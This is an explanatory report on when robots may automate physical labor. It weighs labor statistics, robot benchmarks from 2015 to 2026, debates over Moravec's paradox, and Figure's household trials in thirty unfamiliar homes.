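# Timelines for robotics and the automation of physical labor

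## What has to happen before physical work is automated

Physical work is work whose result depends on moving, handling or changing objects, or on caring for bodies, in a particular place. Examples include bricklaying, cooking, boiler repair and nursing the bedridden. Cognitive work is work that a person could in principle do through a computer alone, such as bookkeeping or programming. Factories have used robot arms for decades, but no machine yet does physical work as generally, reliably and cheaply as people do. Estimates of when one will do so range from a few years to half a century. Software may well take over much of cognitive work first. People disagree about how much that gap would matter for transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world compares with that of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

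### How much work is physical

Most jobs mix physical and non-physical work (plumbers also write invoices), so any figure for the physical share depends on where one draws the line. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics classifies jobs by the strength they require. According to its *Strength levels*, 30.3 percent of American workers in 2025 had sedentary jobs, which involve standing for no more than a third of the day and lifting at most ten pounds. The other 70 percent or so had more physically demanding jobs, with 33.7 percent at the "light" level, 29.1 percent at "medium" (lifting 26 to 50 pounds occasionally, for instance) and 6.9 percent at "heavy" or above.

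Seventy percent is too high as a measure of physical work, though. Nearly all middle school teachers count as "light", largely because they stand, but teaching is not mainly a matter of moving objects. Counting jobs that use the hands doesn't help either, because that includes office workers as well as bricklayers. More than 99.5 percent of workers need "gross manipulation", or basic handling, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *May the (Labor) Force be with You* (2026).

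Another approach is to ask which jobs could be done away from the workplace. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How many jobs can be done at home?*, classified all US occupations and found that 37 percent of jobs, accounting for 46 percent of all wages, could be done entirely from home. The share was lower in poorer countries, where more of the work is physical. The method tends to overestimate the share, because Dingel and Neiman excluded only jobs with a feature that clearly prevents home working and neglected many lesser obstacles. A later analysis by the research institute Epoch AI used a language model to label individual tasks instead of whole occupations. It classified about 34 percent of tasks as remote, but all five of the most important tasks were remote in only 13 percent of occupations. Part of the difference is probably due to the studies' purposes. Dingel and Neiman wanted to know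 what people could do from home in a pandemic, when everyone put up with poorer substitutes, while Epoch AI wanted to know what software might take over. The 13 percent figure is more relevant here, because it implies that most occupations would still need someone on site after software had taken over every task it could.

At least 63 percent of American jobs must be done in a particular place, but that includes teachers and receptionists, who are there mainly for other people. Jobs that require medium strength or more make up 36 percent, but that leaves out most laundry workers and waiters, whose work the Bureau classes as light. Physical work in the strict sense is probably the core of between a third and two thirds of jobs, and the sources do not support a much more exact estimate.

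### Scripted and autonomous, moving and handling

ISO's international standard for robot vocabulary (2021) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy", and the degree can be very small. Most industrial robots are programmable arms that repeat a script. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of what robots could do at the start of 2026, gives the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. The arm doesn't need to locate the joint, because the factory delivers every frame to the same spot. An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses its movements accordingly. The survey puts the large majority of installed industrial robots outside that class, so the number of robots in factories is a poor guide to how soon machines will take on the work that people still do there.

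Physical tasks can also be divided into navigation, which means getting from place to place, and manipulation, which means changing the position or state of objects by contact, such as by gripping, folding, pouring or screwing. Navigation is well ahead, which Rivière and Denain explain by its greater tolerance for error. A robot can cross a room ten centimetres off its path, but it can't pick up a glass if its reach is off by that much. Manipulation also involves contact forces, which navigation mostly avoids, and skills practised in simulation transfer less reliably to reality. Robots already deliver meals on city streets and inspect underwater pipelines. Commercial manipulation exists mainly where a company can arrange the surroundings to suit the machine, as Amazon does for Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks goods out of storage pods in an area closed to people.

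Vulcan is also a specialized robot, and so is Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than a person, but needs an employee to bring it to the right container first. A general-purpose robot would be one that its owner could give many different tasks in different places without re-engineering it for each. It need not be a humanoid, though people often picture it as one. Humanoids have a roughly human body plan, on legs or a wheeled base (some counts exclude the wheeled ones), but they can be as narrow in their abilities as a welding arm. A pair of arms on a cart can be fairly general.

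### Clearing a table

The remaining terms are easiest to learn from one chore. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a test in which a one-armed robot has to sort twelve objects on a table, putting the dishes and utensils into one container and the trash into another.

The program that controls the arm, called a policy, takes in what the robot senses and outputs its next movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical recent policy, built at the company Physical Intelligence. It receives images from several cameras, the current positions of the robot's joints and an instruction in words. It then outputs a short series of movement commands, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the policy receives new input and produces the next series. The policy is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, because the company took a model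 already trained on pictures and text and trained it further to output movements.

Most of the training examples come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. The designer of a set of household challenges for robots, interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, says that somebody steers the robot through the task hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings. Training adjusts the policy until, in a given situation, it moves the robot much as the person did. The *GR-3 Technical Report* (2025) from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, describes recording 35,000 such examples with 101 objects, about 69 hours in all, to teach a robot one task, picking up a named object and putting it in a container. Companies also use teleoperation to get work done when the policy fails, and sometimes to make a video,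 so a video of a robot doing a chore may show a robot controlled by a person. Rivière and Denain suspect that a plant-watering demonstration by Neo, a household robot from the company 1X, was teleoperated.

The usual measure of how well a robot clears a table is its success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, which depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. *π0* (2024), on an earlier Physical Intelligence model, gives one point for each object sorted correctly. *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026) counts the share of objects in the tray only as "progress" and requires all of them for success. The two measures can give very different results. A robot that handles each object correctly 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, clears a table of twelve objects without a mistake about 54 percent of the time (0.95¹²).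 To clear the whole table 95 percent of the time, it would need to get each object right about 99.6 percent of the time.

The tested task can also be narrower than its name suggests. "Table clearing" in *Beyond Policy Patches* (2026) means passing two bowls from one gripper to the other and stacking them in a basket that never moves. Tests often use few trials. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* uses ten for each policy and task. A robot that fails one time in five would complete ten trials without a failure in about one of every nine such tests.

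A robot that clears the table in the laboratory may fail in somebody's kitchen. A skill transfers if the robot keeps it when the objects, the place or the task differ from those in training. An attempt is zero-shot if the robot has had no training or practice on that task. ByteDance tested transfer by trying its robot at a checkout counter, a meeting room, a desk and a break room that were not in its training data, and with 45 objects that were not in its robot recordings. In *Diffusion-VLA* (2024), a robot clearing a table placed 72.9 percent of objects correctly when all were familiar, and 70.8 percent when the experimenters mixed in unfamiliar ones. These figures come from twelve trials with three to five objects each, which are too few to tell a small loss from a fairly serious one.

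Ai and colleagues had π0.7 fold a T-shirt on a type of robot for which the training data included no laundry, and it did as well as expert teleoperators on their first tries with that robot. This was zero-shot only for the robot's body, because the model had already learned folding from other robots. The result is an advance because it means a new machine need not start from scratch, but it doesn't show that the model can invent a skill. Rivière and Denain regard transfer as the main bottleneck between demonstrations and useful work, and they advise readers to assume that a skill won't transfer unless somebody has shown that it does.

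### Three waits

A timeline for automating physical work has three parts: the time until robots can do a task at an acceptable standard, the time until enough robots exist to do a meaningful share of it, and the time until employers and households hand it over to them. The last part depends on price, law, insurance, the layout of buildings and habit. Even if a robot control policy could clear any table in any home, very little physical work would change that week, because almost nobody would own the robot.

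Automating cognitive work requires little waiting for hardware to be produced, since a new program can run on existing computers. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) emphasizes this difference in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He estimates that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations, that software then typically takes twenty years or more to spread and hardware takes longer, and that a technology reshapes the economy only after more than fifty years of deployment at scale. He thinks forecasters go wrong by confusing these time scales and assuming that every stage moves at the pace of research. He generalizes from cases he picked himself, and when a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, he dismissed the idea without much argument. Separating the time scales is useful even to someone who rejects his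 estimates of their lengths.

Adding the waits for skill, production and adoption together would overstate the total, because they overlap. If skill needed five more years, production ten and adoption fifteen (numbers chosen only for the arithmetic), the total would be thirty years in sequence but fifteen if all three ran at once. To some extent they already do. 1X offers its Neo robot for $20,000, or $500 a month, well before any robot can run a household. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, with people taking over by teleoperation in many of the awkward cases. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, lists the people behind Waymo's driverless taxis: customer agents, remote staff who can tell a stuck car what to do, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers leave open. In each case,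 customers are getting used to the machine and a manufacturer is learning to build it while its skills are still incomplete.

Robots already at work can also shorten the wait for more skilled ones by supplying training data. Physical Intelligence, for example, trained π0.7 partly on recordings of earlier models working autonomously, including their failures. But early deployment is limited, because a company will not build a million robots that need a person to support each one, and buyers who have had a bad first robot may be slow to buy a second.

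### What "a robot can do this" means

A single sentence about automation can describe many different events, as laundry folding shows. Rivière and Denain collected the evidence on laundry folding up to February 2026, and it forms a rough progression.

The weakest evidence of a robot's ability is a video, which shows that it folded something at least once. Several companies had such videos. Repeated trials with a count of failures are stronger evidence. Physical Intelligence reported 95 percent success on T-shirts and shorts and 75 percent on harder items such as jeans. DYNA Robotics went further and ran a robot for 24 hours without human help. The robot folded more than 850 napkins at about 60 percent of human speed, with a success rate of 99.4 percent, or around five failures in a day.

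DYNA had also reached the level of paid work. Over three months its robot folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients, who accepted 99 percent of them. A profitable deployment is a higher level than a paid pilot because the fees must cover the robot, its repairs and the people who look after it. The towel count does not show whether they did. The highest level is majority use, when machines fold most of the laundry that people now fold, and nothing was close to it in February 2026. No company had a robot commercially folding the full range of ordinary clothes, and Rivière and Denain rated the task as a whole "validated in lab", the middle grade of a five-step readiness scale.

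Videos and trials of robots folding laundry include jeans and shirts, while the paid work is folding towels and napkins, which are flat, uniform and plentiful. People may therefore disagree about whether robots can fold laundry even when they have the same facts.

Forecast dates also depend on which milestone the forecaster has in mind. In 2018 Brooks predicted when a robot would be able to find its way around just about any American home, with its steps and clutter. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. These dates span nine years, yet they cover only navigation, not folding laundry or clearing tables, and they stop short of majority use. In July 2026 Brooks wrote that nobody had yet given the demonstration and that both product dates were in danger. His dates are also the earliest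 he thinks possible, whereas many forecasters give the year by which they consider an event as likely as not. Two people who expect household robots in 2030 and 2045 may disagree about the technology, or one may mean the first expensive model on sale and the other a machine in most homes.

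## Moravec's paradox and whether it predicts anything

People who expect machines to take over cognitive work long before physical work often cite Moravec's paradox. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to make them perceive the world and move about as well as a one-year-old.

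Moravec gave an evolutionary explanation: he thought the sensory and motor regions of the human brain encode a billion years of experience of the world, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People see and move so well that they don't notice how hard it is, and algebra feels hard mainly because they are bad at it. An engineer who copies an old skill therefore has to match a much better design than one who copies a new skill.

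The observation could be right even if the explanation is wrong. But forecasters need the explanation, because a list of what computers couldn't do in 1988 does little to help them predict progress on other tasks unless they know why the listed tasks were hard.

### Erdil's reconstruction

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Ege Erdil (2024) tried to repair the explanation. He pointed out that an ability's age alone can't be what matters, since basic communication is very old and computers still exchange information far faster than people do.

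Erdil's argument starts with the size of the genome. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. Recording the strength of each in one byte would take 100 terabytes. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes (two bits per pair would make it 750, but that doesn't change the conclusion). It is more than 100,000 times too small to list the connections, so it can specify only the brain's general layout, its method of learning and some basic instincts. Moravec's billion years of experience therefore can't be stored in detail in a newborn's brain. Each child inherits a talent for learning skills such as grasping a cup, but still has to learn them. Erdil compares evolution to the engineer who designs a neural network and its training procedure, and childhood to the training.

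He then estimates how much computation that training takes. If each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and each firing counts as about one arithmetic operation, the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, roughly as many as one H100, a common AI chip. A 30-year-old has lived about a billion seconds, which gives a total of 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. Leading AI systems are already trained with at least that much computation and far more data. Erdil concludes that the brain must have better learning algorithms for the tasks people still do better.

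Erdil expects those advantages in skills that are old and that mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. Sight and movement meet both conditions. Communication doesn't meet the second, because an animal gains little from expressing itself well to others that can't understand it. Research-level reasoning is too recent to meet the first. This argument assumes that better designs existed for evolution to find. Erdil considers the weakness of current AI at some tasks to be evidence for that assumption, but not decisive evidence.

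People should differ little in traits that evolution has selected for strongly. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as a neighbour's, for example, while one mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another. Erdil therefore predicts that AI will automate a task sooner when there is a wider gap between the median person and the best person with the same training. He offers this as one signal among many.

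He expects the abstract parts of mathematics and science (including AI research) to be automated early, along with software engineering, writing novels, composing music and making digital art. He also puts the remote parts of senior management in this group, though he expects AI to make managers more productive rather than replace them. He expects the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated late. He doesn't group teachers and pharmacists with them, because they work in person but don't need much dexterity.

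The variance test is the weakest part of Erdil's argument. In the comments on his essay at the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players are far beyond what almost anyone could reach with training. Another replied that those sports are not ancient skills, whereas walking and running are. An ordinary 30-year-old can finish a marathon in about nine hours, roughly four and a half times the record of about two, but couldn't beat a top chess player even with four and a half times as much thinking time. This distinction saves the test but makes it hard to use, because someone must first decide whether a job counts as an old skill or a new one. Surgery, for example, is a modern craft that relies on ancient control of the hands. Erdil expects it to be automated late because it needs dexterity, but he doesn't measure how much surgeons differ.

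### Narayanan's objection

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects both the observation and the explanation in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published by AI as Normal Technology in January 2026. He says nobody has tested the observation. Testing it would require rating a fair sample of tasks by how hard each is for people and for AI, then plotting one rating against the other. Instead, AI researchers discuss the tasks that interest them. They ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe, because programmers handle thousands of these routinely. They also ignore tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts, because there is no progress to discuss. That leaves tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, such as soccer (easy for people) and searching the web (easy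 for machines).

If there were a hundred tasks of each of the four kinds, difficulty for people and difficulty for machines would be uncorrelated. But anyone who left out the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both would find a perfect negative correlation in the rest.

*Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* draws a similar conclusion, that how hard a task is for humans is unrelated, rather than inversely related, to how hard it is for machines. Erdil disagrees because he thinks brains and artificial neural networks work on similar principles, so the same tasks would be hard for both if natural selection had not favoured some skills over others.

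Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is a shallow skill that a machine could acquire without other abilities. Moravec had in mind programs like STRIPS, which in the 1970s worked out how to stack blocks by manipulating symbols. Such programs did well where the rules were fixed and complete but failed elsewhere, because reasoning about the real world needs common sense.

Narayanan's best historical case is computer vision, which was a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines until neural networks suddenly became good at recognizing objects around 2012. Most of the ideas behind those networks predated Moravec's book, but the use of graphics chips to run them was missing. Someone who trusted the paradox in 2011 would have had no warning. Narayanan thinks robotics could advance just as suddenly, and that the paradox gives people false comfort about this.

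The best reply is to drop the claim about all tasks and keep one about paid work, which is what matters for a timeline. Few people earn a living from tasks that are easy for both people and machines, since software already does them. Few jobs consist of things nobody can do, though stock picking may be an exception. Most paid work is therefore work that people can do and machines can't yet, and the paradox becomes a claim about the order in which machines will learn it. Researchers' lack of interest doesn't explain why handling objects comes late in that order. Brooks traces research on robot manipulation back to Heinrich Ernst in 1961, and laboratories have spent decades on humanoids.

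Vision can fit this narrower claim too. It did come late. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but couldn't outline the cats in a photograph as well as people do until the 2010s. Erdil also expects early automation wherever AI can train on far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. But if enough data can cancel the effect of a skill's evolutionary age, forecasters can't predict the order of automation from evolution alone and must also know which tasks will get the data.

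### The record to December 2026

Mathematics has gone the way Erdil expected. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that implies much about how prime numbers are spaced. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he published the proof only as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, without an ordinary paper. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its main library certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on the Lean community blog.

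On December 2 Anthropic released a second result, which it credited to an internal Claude model. The result answers the invariant subspace problem by constructing an operator on an infinite-dimensional space that maps no smaller closed subspace into itself except the zero subspace. The website Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal proof for *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), and three independent proof checkers accepted it.

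In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) tested five robot policies on eight simulated tasks, several based on classic studies of child development. In one, the policy briefly sees a ball beneath one of two upside-down mugs before the mugs drop and hide it. The policy must then lift the right mug. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought children could find a hidden object this way before their first birthday. The best policies succeeded in 0.3 percent of 1,000 scenes. They stacked two to four blocks in order of size in 0.2 percent, though STRIPS could plan such a stack about half a century earlier. None of the five policies got an object out of a closed container, and none succeeded more than 30 percent of the time on any task.

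The contrast supports less than it seems to. A famous theorem and a ball under a mug come from the two groups of tasks that Narayanan says people always pick. The standards also differ, since one success in a thousand attempts is enough for a proof but useless in a kitchen. The Riemann hypothesis wasn't easy for AI either. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

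The robot failures also have ordinary causes. The policies in the mug test cannot use what they saw earlier, so they cannot remember where a ball went. All five had trained on the same robot recordings, in which clutter and hidden objects are rare, and Guru and colleagues suspect that this matters more than any policy's design. A different kind of controller did much better on a similar task. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) had a general AI model, with no training on the task, command a real arm to cover several cubes with cups and then uncover the yellow one. It succeeded in all nine trials, taking almost four minutes on average, while two specialized policies never succeeded.

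Machines can now keep track of a hidden object, but they still struggle with physical contact. Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRoboCritic*, classified the failed actions of a general model controlling robots. Bad grasps were the most common failure overall, and misalignment was the most common in jobs that required a tight fit. Only 0.2 percent of failures involved the robot acting on a different object, category or order from the one the model had said it intended. That figure excludes bad plans that the robot carried out faithfully, so it doesn't rule out faulty reasoning as a cause of other failures.

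Erdil deserves credit for predicting in December 2024 that AI would automate mathematical research early and dexterous work late. The Riemann proof is some evidence against Narayanan's claim, made ten months earlier, that replacing human experts in open-ended fields such as scientific research was "still very much unsolved". But he had also suggested that AI reasoning is limited mainly where its answers can't be checked, and in formal mathematics a computer checks every line. The proofs therefore support the order Erdil predicted, but they don't show that evolution is the reason for it.

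### Other explanations for the same pattern

A rival explanation, which fits 1988 particularly well, is that programmers then had to write down the rules a machine would follow, and people can state the rules of checkers but not how they recognize a face or catch a ball. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had described such unspoken knowledge in 1966. In their 2013 forecast of computerization, Frey and Osborne still assumed that programmers would have to plan for every contingency. According to Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*, later advances in machine learning overturned that assumption. Since machines can now learn from examples, unspoken knowledge can't be the whole reason that robots still lag.

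A shortage of training examples might explain why physical tasks are hard for robots. Language models learned from a large share of all books and the web, as Newman (2026) notes in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, but no comparable record of physical work exists. When researchers supply examples, robots can learn quickly. *Copper-Policy* (2026) compared three policies that had each learned to fold a towel from 300 demonstrations. Each policy folded the towel completely in 44 to 49 of 50 trials, though always on the same robot with the same cameras. Folding a towel and lifting a mug both rely on hand control that evolved long ago, so evolutionary age can't easily explain why a robot would succeed at one and fail at the other.

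A child doesn't need 300 lessons, which Erdil could cite as evidence that the brain has the better learning method. But children also learn to speak from far less language than a chatbot needs, and Erdil counts language as a recent skill. If the brain learns both kinds of skill more efficiently, the amount of available data better explains why chatbots came first.

Feedback is also less reliable in robotics. A proof checker accepts or rejects every attempt, whereas Guru and colleagues found that AI models watching videos of their robots had trouble telling success from failure. Irpan (2024), in *Tragedies of Reality*, attributes the friction in robotics research more to reality than to hardware, since a robot's program observes its surroundings unreliably and can't confirm that its actions had the intended effect. Experiments are also slow and expensive. SOTA Letters' *Accelerating Robotics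 at Software Speed* describes robotics researchers who let AI agents write their code while they record another hour of teleoperation and wait two weeks for a replacement motor.

The evolutionary account also has trouble explaining why robot navigation is well ahead of manipulation. Animals moved around long before any of them had hands, so by that account navigation should be harder to automate. Rivière and Denain's explanation, that navigation tolerates larger errors, fits better.

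These explanations have different consequences for a timeline. If robots lack a learning method that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to refine, nobody can say when researchers will find an equivalent, and extra spending may not bring it much closer. If they mainly lack examples, robots to experiment on and good ways to check results, companies can buy more of these. The towel trials and the history of vision suggest that such spending can achieve a lot, but they don't show whether it will be enough for work that depends on delicate contact in unfamiliar places.

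## What robots can do, measured since 2015

Two contests in 2015 are a good baseline for judging progress because the organizers, not the robots' builders, set the tasks and counted the results. In May, Amazon gave each robot twenty minutes to take twelve ordinary products off a warehouse shelf. The winner, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten, a rate of 30 an hour. The organizers put a person's rate at about 400. Robots in Amazon's own warehouses have since become much better. Rivière and Denain describe the company's Vulcan arm as close to human speed on each item, and roboticists told them that robots in such warehouses succeed more than 99 percent of the time.

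In June 2015, DARPA, a research agency of the US military, held the finals of a contest for disaster-response robots. The course had eight tasks, including driving a car, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. A South Korean team, KAIST, won by finishing all eight in under 45 minutes, while several other robots fell over. Human operators guided the robots over a deliberately unreliable radio link, so the results depended on the operators as well as the robots. Ten years later, a robot could get through a self-closing door with no operator.

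OpenAI trained a policy to control a five-fingered robot hand entirely in simulation, randomly varying friction, colours and object sizes so that real conditions would fall within the range covered in training. In 2018 the hand could turn a block to a requested orientation, and in 2019 it could turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, though an ordinary algorithm worked out which turns to make. It completed the hardest scrambles in about 20 percent of attempts and easier ones in about 60 percent. OpenAI later closed its robotics team. Most progress on everyday chores has since come from simple two-finger grippers and policies that copy human demonstrations.

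Google's RT-1, from December 2022, was an early large example of such copying. Google spent 17 months recording about 130,000 demonstrations on 13 robots. RT-1 carried out familiar instructions in 97 percent of attempts and new ones in 76 percent. Its 2023 successor, RT-2, started from a model that had already learned from pictures and text on the web. This raised success in unfamiliar situations from 32 to 62 percent. Most of the tasks were picking something up, moving it or opening a drawer.

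Physical Intelligence's π0 surpassed both models in 2024 by doing longer chores. It folded laundry and cleared tables, but mostly in settings like those in its training data. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) argues that the biggest challenge in robotics is doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects, not dexterity. The π0.5 model was trained on data from about 104 homes and tidied kitchens and bedrooms in other homes. According to Rivière and Denain, it did nearly as well as a version trained in the test homes. It often failed on the first try, though.

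### The Robot Olympics

Companies usually test robots on tasks they choose themselves. As an alternative, the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Robot Olympics" of everyday chores, with bronze, silver and gold tasks in each of five events. He tried to pick chores that robots with cameras, simple grippers and no sense of touch could not do.

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes the company's attempt a few months later. Its robots won gold in three events by going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan. They took silver in the other two by turning a sock inside out and using a dog waste bag. The hardware ruled out gold in those events because the gripper was too wide to fit inside a dress shirt sleeve and could peel an orange only with a tool, which broke the rules.

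Average success across the tasks was 52 percent, so a gold medal meant that a robot could do the task, but not reliably. The company needed less than nine hours of new recordings for most tasks. It also trained an ordinary vision and language model on the tasks, without the broad robot training behind its own policy, and that model never succeeded at any of them. The company's policy had therefore benefited from its training on other robot tasks, and this transfer matters more for a timeline than any single medal.

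Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. He had expected spreading peanut butter and inserting a key to require force sensors, which Physical Intelligence's robots don't have. Rivière and Denain are more cautious about the robot's performance on the key task. The robot took about five times as long as a person. It also turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned those particular locks.

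### Fourteen tasks in February 2026

Rivière and Denain graded robots on fourteen tasks for Epoch AI, using the best robot for each task. They considered reliability, speed, cost and transfer, and assigned each task one of five readiness levels.

| Level | What robots had shown | Industrial tasks | Household tasks | Navigation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | Assemble IKEA furniture | Cook simple meals | None |
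| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects precisely | Water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the trash | None |
| Validated in lab | Most of the required skills, with reasonable reliability, in controlled settings | Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom | None |
| Pilot deployment | Real use within a limited area or role | None | None | Transport a person in a building; deliver food |
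| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Pick and place varied items | None | Maneuver underwater |

Every navigation task had moved beyond the laboratory, but no household task had. Robots had done only fragments of the two tasks at the early research stage. In the closest attempt at furniture assembly, a robot at Berkeley held planks in position while a person drove all the screws. Several robots could make one dish, such as an omelet or a peanut butter sandwich, but no general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad.

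The levels depend partly on how Rivière and Denain defined the tasks. Their robot cook had to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, which they acknowledge is a higher bar than the one for furniture. Nobody had attempted their PC task, which required a robot to connect at least three kinds of cable, some of them inside a cramped case. But an easier version of a task that is still far from solved can already be useful to a factory. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99 percent reliability.

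Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, with wide variation. Figure, an American company that makes humanoids, showed one sorting packages for an hour at about a quarter of a worker's speed. Physical Intelligence's robot took at least ten times as long as a person to fold jeans, and about twenty times as long to fold an inside-out T-shirt. Rivière and Denain don't consider speed the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day and few people mind if their laundry takes all afternoon. For an employer, the longer hours only partly make up for the low speed. In 20 hours, a robot three times slower than a person does nearly seven hours of human work, but one ten times slower does only two.

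Some researchers consider the main obstacle to be transfer, meaning whether a robot's skills carry over to unfamiliar homes and objects. Laundry and tidying were the only household tasks with good evidence of transfer. For example, a robot running one of Physical Intelligence's models folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Even the laundry and tidying tests left out some ordinary variations, which can matter in any chore. A robot that can load an empty dishwasher in a new kitchen may fail when the machine is nearly full or food has dried onto the plates.

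### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure tested transfer on a larger scale. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in humanoids running a new policy, Helix 2.5, to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. The robots completed 56 percent of the trials, as Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, announced that the robots were working "without any new training" (Adcock, 2026), meaning that they had no training specific to the homes. Figure had already trained the policy on all three chores elsewhere, and only the rooms and the particular toys, towels and bedding were new. The company calls this zero-shot, but it tests only transfer to new places and objects, not the ability to do chores the robot has never learned.

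Figure's robots succeeded in 67 percent of trials with beds, 62 percent with towels and 40 percent with toys, out of 140 trials for each chore, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). A robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, or fold all four towels and put them in one. A trial failed if it ran over time or if a person had to step in for safety. The robots were also slow, taking more than five minutes on four towels in one video, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

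Figure attributes the result to Index, its collection of human behaviour, much of it videos that people upload through an app, according to Figure's *Introducing Index*. A policy with the same design and the same training on the three chores, but without Index, succeeded in only 9 percent of trials. The comparison was well controlled, but the weaker policy started from random settings, with no earlier training, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. Many other companies start from a model already trained on pictures and text, as Figure did with its previous policy, Helix 02. The experiment therefore shows that human data is much better than no earlier training, but not how much better it is than the usual starting point.

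A looser comparison still suggests that the gain is real. Helix 2.5 did as well in unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 did at a single site where Figure had collected training data, and it needed half as much data on the chores themselves, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Other things also changed between the two versions, so Index may not account for all of the gain.

Competitors were less impressed, 极客公园 reports. Tony Zhao, who runs the household-robot company Sunday Robotics, pointed to the 183 failures and wrote that useful work requires both generalization and reliability. Nikolai Ensslen, another robotics entrepreneur, argued that the figures prove policies trained by imitation can't generalize at all, since a robot that generalizes should succeed every time in a new place. That standard is too strict, because a policy that had merely memorized its training rooms would not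 make two out of three beds in strangers' bedrooms. Zhao's objection is harder to answer, because few people would leave a robot unsupervised around glassware or children if it failed nearly half the time.

The test may also slightly overstate what the robots can do. Figure chose the homes, and the 极客公园 reporter thought they still looked like 30 well-lit show flats. According to Salvador, Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

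### Reliability over many steps

Small error rates add up over a long chore, as they do when a robot clears twelve objects from a table. If a chore has 20 steps, any mistake spoils it, and mistakes are again independent, a robot that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish 36 percent of its attempts (0.95²⁰). With 99 percent reliability per step it will finish 82 percent, and with 99.9 percent it will finish 98 percent. Going from 95 to 99.9 percent reliability means cutting mistakes per step by a factor of fifty.

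The same arithmetic, run backwards, gives a success rate per item for Figure's robots. If they put away all of about 14 toys in 40 percent of trials, they handled each toy correctly about 94 percent of the time. A 62 percent success rate with four towels works out to about 89 percent per towel. Tidying had the lowest score of the three chores, but the robots were probably more reliable with a single toy than with a single towel, and scored lower because the larger number of toys gave them more chances to fail.

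Mistakes don't always spoil the chore, however, since a robot that drops a toy can pick it up again. If the robot with 95 percent reliability notices every mistake and gets one more try at the step, with the same chance of success, its reliability per step rises to 99.75 percent. It finishes the 20 steps 95 percent of the time instead of 36. Noticing and correcting mistakes may be an easier way to make robots reliable than near-perfect movements. Helix 2.5 could do some of this, for example by stepping back and changing its stance when it was badly placed. But retries take time, and they can't fix a broken glass or a burnt sauce. Rivière and Denain give unrecoverable errors as one reason cooking is so hard for robots.

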